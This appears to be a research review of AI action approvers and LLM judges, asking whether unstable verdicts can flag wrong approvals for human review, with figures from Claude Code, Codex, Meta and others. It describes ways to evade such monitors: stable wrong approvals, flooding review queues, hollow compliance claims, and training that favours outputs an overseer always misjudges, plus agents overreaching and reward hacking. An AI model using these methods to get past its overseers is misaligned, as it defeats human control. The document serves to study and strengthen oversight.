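A judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a verdict, can contain information that the verdict doesn't. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human preferences from these activations. They compared it with other methods on six judges and four benchmarks, giving each method the same 256 human labels.

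| Method | Passes through the model per item | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 | 56.8% |
| Prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position | 1 | 61.7% |
| Average over both answer orders | 2 | 60.0% |
| Majority of five samples | 5 | 58.1% |
| Probe, using both answer orders | 2 | 68.2% |

The probe therefore used less computing than five samples and was more accurate. Its accuracy advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where the length of an answer predicts the human label unusually well. It had almost no advantage on the other two benchmarks. In a larger test with 50 judges, some of the gain on LLMBar remained after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. But when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, probes gave no advantage. Action approvers also rule on one item at a time, so they may benefit less.

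Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to estimate the probability that a verdict is right and compared them with agreement among ten sampled verdicts. With Llama 70B on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, the probe had a calibration error of 0.025, against 0.202 for sampling, and used about a tenth of the computation. On RewardBench, an easier set, the probe's estimates were too low, and its error was larger than that of sampling, 0.067 against 0.041.

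Better-calibrated methods did not always detect errors better. On JudgeBench, a harder set of answer pairs, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for semantic entropy.

Both kinds of probe need labelled verdicts and access to the model's activations, and a builder may have to retrain them when the judge changes. Output probabilities are a simpler substitute where the provider reveals them. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using all the answer probabilities from each sample instead of only its final answer.

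### One call to a stronger model

Instead of asking a cheap model several times, a builder could spend the same money on one verdict from a better model. Lail and Markham come closest to comparing the two. Their judges scored four responses to each of about 1,750 prompts from RewardBench 2, and a result counted as correct only if the right response scored higher than all the others, with no tie for first.

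| Judge | Scores averaged per response | Accuracy | Cost relative to one GPT-5.4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 72.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 84.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 |

Eight scores from a smaller model beat one from a larger model at similar cost, and three scores captured about 70 per cent of the gain from eight. Adding one sentence telling the judge what to focus on was cheaper, and raised GPT-5.4's single-score accuracy to 74.7 per cent at 1.1 times the cost.

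The result may not carry over to yes/no approvals. Ties counted as errors, and averaging eight GPT-5.4 scores reduced ties from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent of cases, so much of the improvement may come from breaking ties, which a single yes/no verdict doesn't have. Variation among the repeated scores was a weak sign of error, with an AUROC of about 0.60. The low cost depended on paying for each prompt only once. By a rough estimate, eight separately worded prompts to GPT-5.4 mini would cost about twice as much as one GPT-5.4 score.

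The choice between querying a cheap model five times and querying a model that costs five times as much once depends on how often the cheap model repeats its mistakes. In the earlier example of an approver that allows 10 per cent of harmful requests per query, 2.4 per cent passed all five queries at a correlation of 0.5. The more expensive model would have to allow less than 2.4 per cent to do better. At a correlation of 0.95, 9.1 per cent passed, so a model only slightly better than the cheap one would be worth the money. A fair comparison would also count the harmless requests that each option sends to a reviewer.

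None of these studies makes that comparison for action approvers with equal computing. Lail and Markham also switched off the models' reasoning, so their results don't show whether one verdict with longer reasoning would work better than several quick ones that use the same total computing.

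## What happens to the approvals that are escalated?

A stability check picks out doubtful approvals, but it prevents harm only if the reviewer then refuses the wrong ones. Let *s* be the share of wrong approvals that never flip, as before, and let *r* be the share of escalated wrong approvals that the reviewer refuses. Then:

share of wrong approvals stopped = (1 − *s*) × *r*

If 60 per cent of wrong approvals never flip, a perfect reviewer stops 40 per cent of all wrong approvals. A reviewer who notices half of the escalated errors stops 20 per cent.

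Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already use action approvers. Neither approver runs a stability check, but the companies' figures help show how many cases a check would escalate and what would happen to them.

### Claude Code takes a second look at refusals

Claude Code's auto mode, the approver in the branch example, is now the default mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a two-stage classifier. First, a fast filter instructed to lean towards blocking gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. The action runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the classifier looks at the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

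Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real "overeager" actions where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These changes go in the direction they do because the reasoning stage receives only refusals, so it can only turn refusals into approvals. That removes false refusals and adds false approvals. A stability check re-examines approvals instead, so it can only remove false approvals, though it also causes more escalations. Anthropic had a good reason to re-examine only refusals, since a filter that blocks one harmless action in 12 would constantly interrupt the agent. But this design never re-examines an action that the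 fast filter wrongly approves.

The same figures give a rough idea of what disagreement between the stages could reveal. Of the 17 per cent of overeager actions that were missed, the fast filter missed 6.6 percentage points, and the reasoning stage allowed the other 10.4 after the filter had flagged them. Escalating every action on which the stages disagreed in this way would have sent a reviewer about six in ten of the missed actions, along with 8.1 per cent of all harmless actions, or 810 in every 10,000. This is a generous estimate for a stability check, because the two stages have deliberately different instructions. The sample is also small. About 9 of 52 overeager actions were missed, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

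The miss rate also depends on the requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, using 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each made the user's aim clear but left the target, scope or risk unclear, as a request like "clean up old branches" does. Auto mode missed some actions that went too far.

### How many more cases would reach a person?

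Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When an action has to leave the sandbox, a separate agent called Auto-review allows or denies it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

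If 5 per cent of the 713 approvals failed a stability check, about 36 more cases would go to a person, raising interruptions from 3 to 39. That is 13 times as many, but far below the 720 that manual approval would have caused. If only 1 per cent failed, the total would be 10.

Most of the extra interruptions would probably be about harmless actions. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were wrong, but suppose 7 were, and 3 of those 7 flipped. The person would then have to find 3 wrong approvals among 36.

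### Do people catch the errors?

Anthropic tested this before making auto mode the default, in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

The testers refused that command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of the time when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with session length.

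The testers did even worse on the commands that matter most to a stability check, the ones the approver allowed. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or 5 per cent. If Anthropic had sent every auto mode approval to these testers, 110 of the 116 errors would still have gone through.

The table applies such rates to the earlier example of 1,000 approvals. Of these, 50 are wrong, and 20 of the wrong ones flip.

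| Share of escalated errors that the reviewer refuses | Wrong approvals stopped | Wrong approvals that go through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 30 |
| 89% | 18 | 32 |
| 13.6% | 3 | 47 |
| 5% | 1 | 49 |

Real reviewers would probably do better than the testers. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. They had no hint that one prompt was different, but an escalated case can come with a warning and the reason for it. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study to support its new default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused, so a high catch rate is hard to judge.

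Ordinary use of Claude Code also suggests that people are careful about some decisions. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They often push back, then, when the question is about what they want done. Plans differ from prompts in many ways, so the gap doesn't prove that people would review commands more carefully if they saw fewer of them.

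### Independent evidence on tired reviewers

Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 people decided on every action. For another group of 44, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and escalated the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task.

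The model escalated every overreaching action, but people then approved 46 per cent of them (142 of 308 decisions). The group that had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some participants may have wanted the extra help, and most let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the group with fewer prompts still approved 40 per cent. Ten prompts are too few to tire anyone much, so fatigue can't be the only reason people approve actions they never asked for.

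The best evidence on the effect of long experience comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth, when they also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on the code. Their approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so they had not become more lenient in general. However, if the agents' code improved, some of the extra approvals were deserved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

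Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described giving up on reviewing their agents' actions because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without showing what the command would do to the files.

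People look harder when they see a sign of trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes visibly failed them. Participants often missed the defects that passed the checks while feeling confident, but readily identified faulty work when the checks failed.

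An unstable verdict could be such a sign. Instead of the usual prompt, the reviewer could see that the approver had allowed the branch deletion four times and blocked it once, along with the reason for the block. Nobody has shown that this works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

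### One bad judge can flood the queue

If reviewers tire, it matters which verdicts have to agree. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, studied a company's system that turns plain-language questions into SQL database queries. An LLM judge decides whether each query faithfully answers its question. They labelled 234 queries themselves and tried a rule that accepts a verdict only if every judge agrees and sends the rest to a person.

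| Rule | Decided automatically | Cases for a person, out of 234 | Kappa with human labels on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three capable judges | 100% | 0 | 0.73 |
| The same three must agree | 89.7% | 24 | 0.79 |
| A fourth judge must agree too | 29.0% | 166 | 0.83 |

The three judges were GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7. The fourth, GPT-4o-mini, was the system's original judge, and it agreed with the human labels barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.04). It rejected 77 per cent of the good queries, often because the results contained unusual values that the question did not require excluding. Adding it sent 142 more cases to a person and slightly raised kappa on the few cases that remained.

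The fall to 29 per cent is larger than it would be in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues drew most of the 234 queries from those GPT-4o-mini had flagged. On 200 queries chosen at random, its kappa was higher, at 0.42, but still mediocre.

Their remedy is a quick test before adding a judge, which counts how often the new judge and an existing one are each right on labelled cases where they disagree. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 154 cases, and GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142 of them, so most of the disagreements were GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen disagreed on only 19 cases, which split 12 to 7, so those were more likely to be hard cases that deserved a person's time. A builder can apply the same test to a new wording of an approver's instructions. If nearly all the refusals that the wording adds are mistakes, it will fill the queue without preventing much harm.

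### Escalation by potential harm

Some systems escalate actions based on how much damage a mistake could do, whatever the overseer's verdict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. It also reports Microsoft's view that only "higher-impact or uncertain actions" should go to people, a criterion that combines potential harm with doubt about the verdict.

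The largest published example comes from Meta. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, which approves some code changes without human review. A change written by an AI agent generally has to pass three layers:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain changes, such as those to open-source code or from sources without a good record.
2. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Depending on the source, the change must be among the safest 20 or 50 per cent. For changes written by people, the default is the safest 5 per cent.
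3. A language model reads the code. It must find no sign of risk and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

A change that fails any layer goes to a person. If the risk model rates a change as dangerous, the language model's confidence can't override that rating. This is the main difference from a stability check, where five confident approvals are enough.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Developers reversed the changes it put into use a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These ratios don't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because it handles only changes selected for being safe. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal.

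Predictions of harm also miss some incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) tested an earlier risk model at Meta. Holding back the riskiest 5 per cent of changes would have caught 18.7 per cent of serious incidents. Holding back the riskiest half would have caught 84.6 per cent, so about 15 per cent came from changes the model rated safer. Codex's sandbox boundary is a cruder measure of potential harm. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the approver evaluates only requests to cross that boundary, so it would not review a command that deletes the wrong file inside the sandbox.

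The best choice depends on both instability, which helps to estimate how likely an approval is to be wrong, and potential harm, which is how much harm a wrong approval would do. In the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, 3.2 per cent of stable approvals and 30 per cent of unstable ones were wrong. The table multiplies these rates by the loss from a wrong approval. It sets the loss from one review at 1 and assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

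| Loss from a wrong approval | Expected loss, stable approval | Expected loss, unstable approval | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.6 | Accept both |
| 20 | 0.64 | 6 | Escalate only the unstable approval |
| 1,000 | 32 | 300 | Escalate both |

Instability changes the decision to escalate an approval only when the loss from a wrong approval is equivalent to about 3 to 31 reviews. Below that range, even an unstable approval isn't worth reviewing, and above it, even a stable one is too risky to accept without review. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent of errors, each review is worth less, and the range rises to about 25 to 230 reviews.

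Deleting colleagues' branches belongs in the bottom row. A rule that escalates any hard-to-undo action on a shared server will catch the deletion even if the approver misreads "clean up" on every query. A stability check is more useful for the many actions whose consequences are moderate or hard to classify in advance.

### Alternatives to a human reviewer

Escalated approvals could go to a stronger model instead of a tired person. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and inferring what the user intended, though they give no figures for the comparison. In Anthropic's study, the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. But those were clear cases, whereas a stability check escalates cases on which one model has already given inconsistent verdicts. Capable models also make many of the same errors, so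 a stronger model may repeat the approver's mistake.

Another option is to give the reviewer more evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an approver called Caper, which judges a command by its effects as well as its text. Caper runs the command in a sandbox with the network disabled and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. The changes stay if the model allows the command; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

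Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
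| The same, plus effects observed in the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These pairs show a limit of any stability check. An approver that reads only the request and the command receives identical text for the dangerous task and its twin, so resampling or rewording cannot tell them apart. If the approver is unsure, a check will escalate both, and a person who sees the same text won't be able to distinguish them either. Observing the effects supplies the missing fact, much as a web search did for the judges that looked for evidence before abstaining.

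The reviewer must still be able to use the evidence. When a weaker model was the approver, showing it the observed effects cut the share of safe twins it blocked from 53.9 to 4.9 per cent, but harm did not fall (25.5 per cent without the evidence and 33.3 per cent with it). Wu and colleagues also designed these tasks to hide the harm from anyone reading the command, which favours their method. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code lowered the share of these tasks that ended in harm from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. On SABER, an existing set of 682 tasks with more varied harms, the share fell from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent.

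A system can also refuse the action and let the agent look for a safer route. Auto mode gives the agent a reason for each refusal and involves a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of Auto-review's denials. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a database migration, but the command for it would also have deleted three tables. After Caper blocked the command, the agent backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

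Refusing unstable approvals this way would shorten the queue. In the Codex snapshot, the agent worked around four of seven denials. If it did as well on the 36 unstable approvals, about 15 would reach a person, making 18 interruptions in total instead of 39. That estimate is probably optimistic, because most unstable approvals are right, and when the user really wants the refused action, there may be no other way to do it. The agent may also find another way to do something harmful that the approver refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises this problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI both stop the agent after repeated refusals.

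These alternatives are of limited use for the branch deletion. A sandbox without a network can't delete anything from the shared server, so it would record little more than an attempted connection. A stronger model might detect the ambiguity, but it can't determine which branches the user meant. After a refusal, the agent could delete the old local branches, list the remote ones and ask whether the user wants those removed from the server as well. The user would still make the final decision, but by answering a question about their own intentions instead of approving another command.

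## Can a wrong approval be made to survive the check?

Yes, an attacker can design a harmful request that the overseer approves every time. An attacker can also submit many harmless requests that get unstable verdicts, filling the queue until reviewers stop reading carefully. Stable mistakes can arise without an attacker too, because a model rewarded for stable approvals may learn to produce outputs that the overseer always misjudges.

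### Empty claims of compliance

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested judges on 168 invented promotions for crypto-assets. The main judge, the open model gpt-oss:120b, decided whether each promotion met one of two principles set by Britain's financial regulator. One requires promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading. The other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers.

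The judge handled paraphrased promotions well. But under the Consumer Duty, its accuracy fell from 0.74 on ordinary promotions to 0.27 on ones with hollow statements of compliance, even though these statements did not change what the correct verdict was. Under the fairness principle, it fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. Sarkar's explanation is that the evidence for the Consumer Duty consists of short factual claims, which an advertiser can simply assert, whereas fairness is a quality of the whole text.

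Only 28 promotions contained such statements, and the figures match 4 correct verdicts out of 15 under the Consumer Duty and 12 out of 13 under the fairness principle. With 15 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.55, though even 0.55 is well below 0.74. Sarkar also assigned all the labels alone, and the same model wrote and judged the promotions.

The benchmark doesn't directly test a stability check, because Sarkar didn't reword the altered promotions and judge them again. But the wrong verdicts would probably survive rewording, since a faithful paraphrase repeats the false claim that misled the judge. An action approver has the same weakness if it reads an agent's claim that the user agreed to delete the shared branches. This is a reason to withhold the agent's explanations from the approver.

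Sarkar also tested a two-stage system, in which a simple keyword counter decided the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones to the judge. Under the fairness principle, this system got every altered promotion wrong. The keyword counter classed them all as clear cases, so none reached the judge, which on its own got 92 per cent of them right. A stability check can fail in the same way, because it too escalates a case only when the first stage's verdict appears uncertain.

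A second judge from another model family, Kimi K2.6, often reached different verdicts. Agreement between the two judges fell from a kappa of 0.49 on the ordinary Consumer Duty promotions to 0.16 on the altered ones, which Sarkar describes as chance level. If a check required both models to approve, a disagreement would send the case to a reviewer. But kappa can be low even when two judges usually agree, so it doesn't show how often the second judge would have objected.

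### The history of image classifiers

Image recognition researchers have tried to use instability to detect adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods and defeated all of them. They concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to them.

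Later designers tested their defences against attackers who knew how those defences worked. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless found ways around all thirteen defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). One of these defences used instability to detect attacks. Its designers assumed that random noise would change the label of an adversarial image more easily than that of an ordinary one, and they reported detecting 71.4 per cent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images that always fooled the classifier and were never caught by the detector. These images appeared more stable than ordinary ones, some of which the detector wrongly flagged.

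Adding more sources of noise didn't help. Against an earlier and weaker attack, the detector caught 17 per cent of images when it used one source of noise and 10 per cent when it used ten. The version with ten sources classified each image thousands of times, but it had to tolerate more variation on each test to keep the false alarm rate the same. A builder who adds perturbations to a stability check, then requires fewer approvals to keep the queue short, could get a similar result.

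These attackers could see everything inside the classifier and adjust an image in tiny steps. Someone attacking a commercial overseer usually has less information and has to work with text, which is harder to adjust gradually. The image results therefore show that a determined attacker can produce stable errors, but not how often an ordinary user would do so.

### Does instability still reveal errors under attack?

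An attacker who doesn't know about a stability check may be easy to catch. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight blur or a rotation of two degrees. They then scored how stable the classifier's label and confidence remained.

On ordinary images, this consistency score predicted errors less well than the classifier's own confidence. In the main group of models, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.88 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Under an attack that was not designed to evade the check, consistency was better at separating attacked images from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence scored 0.37 because the attack made the classifier very confident in the wrong label.

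Kalita and Singh then tested an attacker who also tried to keep the label stable. The attacker knew which six changes the check used, but not the random noise it would draw. The table gives results for four models.

| How strongly the attacker sought stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of consistency, attacked or clean | AUROC of consistency, wrong or right label | AUROC of confidence, wrong or right label |
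|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Moderately | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Strongly | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

When the attacker put the most weight on stability, attacked images became more stable than clean ones, so the check could no longer identify them. But nearly all of those attacks failed to change the label. An overseer needs to detect wrong verdicts, and consistency still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

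Kalita and Singh conclude that their attacker could fool the model or stay stable, but rarely both. The middle row is less reassuring, because the attacker still changed the label 70 per cent of the time while making the attack harder to detect. Kalita and Singh tested only one way of combining the two aims, and Tramèr and colleagues managed to fool an older detector while staying stable, so the trade-off may partly reflect a weak attack.

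Tests on language models show a similar advantage for repeated answers over stated or calculated confidence. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) compared 19 ways of estimating uncertainty, using Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most methods. Prompts designed to make the model overconfident impaired them more, particularly when methods based on word probabilities were used with GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compared several answers were less affected, but the prompts weren't designed to make wrong answers consistent.

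A model's confidence can stay high even when an attack succeeds. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports attacks on models that answer questions about video with sound. One attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time, yet the models' average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. The study measured the probability of a single answer, so it doesn't show whether repeated or reworded questions would have revealed the errors.

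The most favourable evidence comes from models that debate one another. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, had five models discuss each question over several rounds, and in one test a compromised model introduced subtle errors. They measured uncertainty by how often the models changed their answers, how often they disagreed and how uncertain the final result was. Accuracy was up to 100 per cent on the least uncertain half of the cases and dropped sharply as they added cases with higher uncertainty. But the compromised model was only trying to mislead the others, not to make them agree on a wrong answer.

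Instability can therefore still be a useful trigger for escalation when an attacker has corrupted the overseer's confidence, but it is much less dependable when the attacker tries to make a wrong approval stable.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

One response to attacks on image classifiers was to prove that small changes could not alter a label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave a method that works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

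Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to the original image smaller than *R* can alter the method's answer, where

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. *R* is a distance, found by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

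With only two labels, *p*_B is 1 − *p*_A and the formula becomes *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). The proof considers the worst possible classifier that still gives the most common label to a share *p*_A of the noisy copies. That classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance *d* towards the boundary lowers the share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/σ)

The label stays the most common as long as this share is above one half, which happens when *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). If σ is 0.5 and *p*_A is 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

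In practice, *p*_A has to be estimated by sampling, and a few unanimous samples guarantee very little. With five matching labels out of five, the 95 per cent lower confidence limit on *p*_A is only 0.55, which gives a distance of 0.12σ. With 100 out of 100, the limit rises to 0.97 and the distance to 1.9σ.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the label is right. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies get the same wrong label, the guarantee covers that label over the same distance as it would a correct one. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes attacked images that received a "spoofed" certificate from defences of this general type.

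Cohen and colleagues therefore report accuracy as well as stability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method gave 49 per cent of images a label that was right and guaranteed to stay the same if the image changed by a distance of less than 0.5. For a distance of 3, the figure was 12 per cent. A distance of 1 is enough to change a single pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

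A label guaranteed to be stable may still be more likely to be right. Kalita and Singh developed a different certificate, which limits the chance that an image is certified but gets a different label under any of six mild changes. With that limit set at 5 per cent, the method certified 23 per cent of images. The classifier correctly labelled 98.9 per cent of the certified images and 82.6 per cent of the others. The certificate was useful evidence of correctness on ordinary images, although it guaranteed only stability.

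Neither guarantee transfers easily to an action approver, because changing one word of a request can change what the user authorised. A certificate for text would need a definition of "small" that excludes such edits.

### Flooding the reviewers

In the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, the check escalates 68, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose someone submits 600 harmless requests that also get unstable approvals. The queue grows to 668 cases, and the share of wrong approvals in it falls from about 30 per cent to about 3 per cent.

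Reviewers are also likely to check a longer queue less carefully. If their refusal rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent, as it did among Anthropic's testers, they would stop about three of the 20 wrong approvals when the queue is short and about one when it is long.

Some models change their verdicts easily when challenged. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine reasoning models up to eight times after each correct answer. Claude 4.5 abandoned 52 per cent of its correct answers at least once, although it often returned to them later. GPT-OSS-120B abandoned only 5 per cent. The models' confidence barely predicted whether they would be right under this pressure (AUROC 0.57).

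An overseer that reads arguments from the person or agent making a request is exposed to the same kind of pressure. Harmless documents placed beside a request can also change a guard model's verdict, as She and colleagues found. Neither study tested whether an attacker could overwhelm a review system, so the size of that risk is unknown.

An attacker can flood the review queue, and the damage depends partly on what happens to cases that nobody has time to review. If they go ahead after a delay, the attacker can get a harmful action through. If they stay blocked, the attack stops other people's work. Blocking is safer for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting branches from a shared server.

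### Training can select stable mistakes

Developers sometimes use an overseer's approval as a reward when training another model. Counting only stable approvals reduces the reward for mistakes that the overseer sometimes detects, but can increase the relative reward for mistakes it never detects.

Suppose the trained model produces correct outputs, ordinary mistakes, and misleading outputs that the overseer almost always accepts. The table gives hypothetical approval rates, assuming independent queries.

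| Output | Approved on one query | Approved on five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 77% |
| Ordinary mistake | 60% | 8% |
| Misleading | 99% | 95% |

In each round, the developer keeps the approved outputs and trains the model to produce them in the same proportions. Each round makes ordinary mistakes 37 per cent less common relative to correct outputs with one query, and 90 per cent less common with the stability check's five queries.

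But the stability check also makes misleading outputs gain on correct ones faster, by 23 per cent per round instead of 4. If the model starts with ten correct outputs for every misleading one, the misleading ones outnumber the correct ones after 12 rounds with the check and after 56 without it. This happens only because the misleading outputs are more stable. If the overseer approved both kinds on 99 per cent of queries, neither would gain on the other.

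Real training is more complicated, but developers have seen related failures with reward models, which score outputs during training. A model may learn to raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. One early attempt to prevent this was to use an ensemble of several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Pinneri and Louizos cite that work as evidence that reward models can respond to superficial features such as length and style. If all the reward models in an ensemble favour the same superficial feature, requiring them to agree won't remove the incentive to exploit it.

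Tang and colleagues later trained groups of debating models with rewards for keeping their answers, agreeing with one another and reaching a confident conclusion. They added a separate reward for matching the known correct answer because "Stability alone is not sufficient". When debates had gone wrong, groups trained this way recovered with more than 25 per cent higher accuracy than groups trained with other methods.

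That remedy needs tasks with known answers, and developers often use an AI overseer because they lack such tasks. They can still mix in some tasks that people have checked. These would have to closely resemble the others, or the model could learn to answer them correctly while continuing to exploit the overseer on the rest.

An overseer can also learn stable mistakes from unbalanced training data. Kalita and Singh found this in classifiers that diagnose eye disease from retinal scans. Drusen, deposits under the retina, appeared in 8 per cent of the training images. One classifier recognised 12 per cent of the drusen test images, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels.

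To test the cause, the researchers removed 98 per cent of the training examples for two of the ten classes in a set of everyday images. The classifier's accuracy on those two classes fell from 77 to 9 per cent. Yet mild changes to images from those classes still left the label unchanged 82 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent before. An approver trained mostly on harmless actions might likewise allow a rare kind of harmful action under almost any wording.

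### Teaching an overseer to ignore paraphrase

Developers can reduce unnecessary escalations by training the overseer to be more consistent, but the training may also remove the variation that would have revealed a mistake.

The method in *Guarding the Meaning* needs no human labels. Pinneri and Louizos scored several paraphrases of a response, chose one target score for the set and trained the guard model to give every paraphrase that score. They compared three ways to choose the target: the average, the median and their own method, which accounts for outliers.

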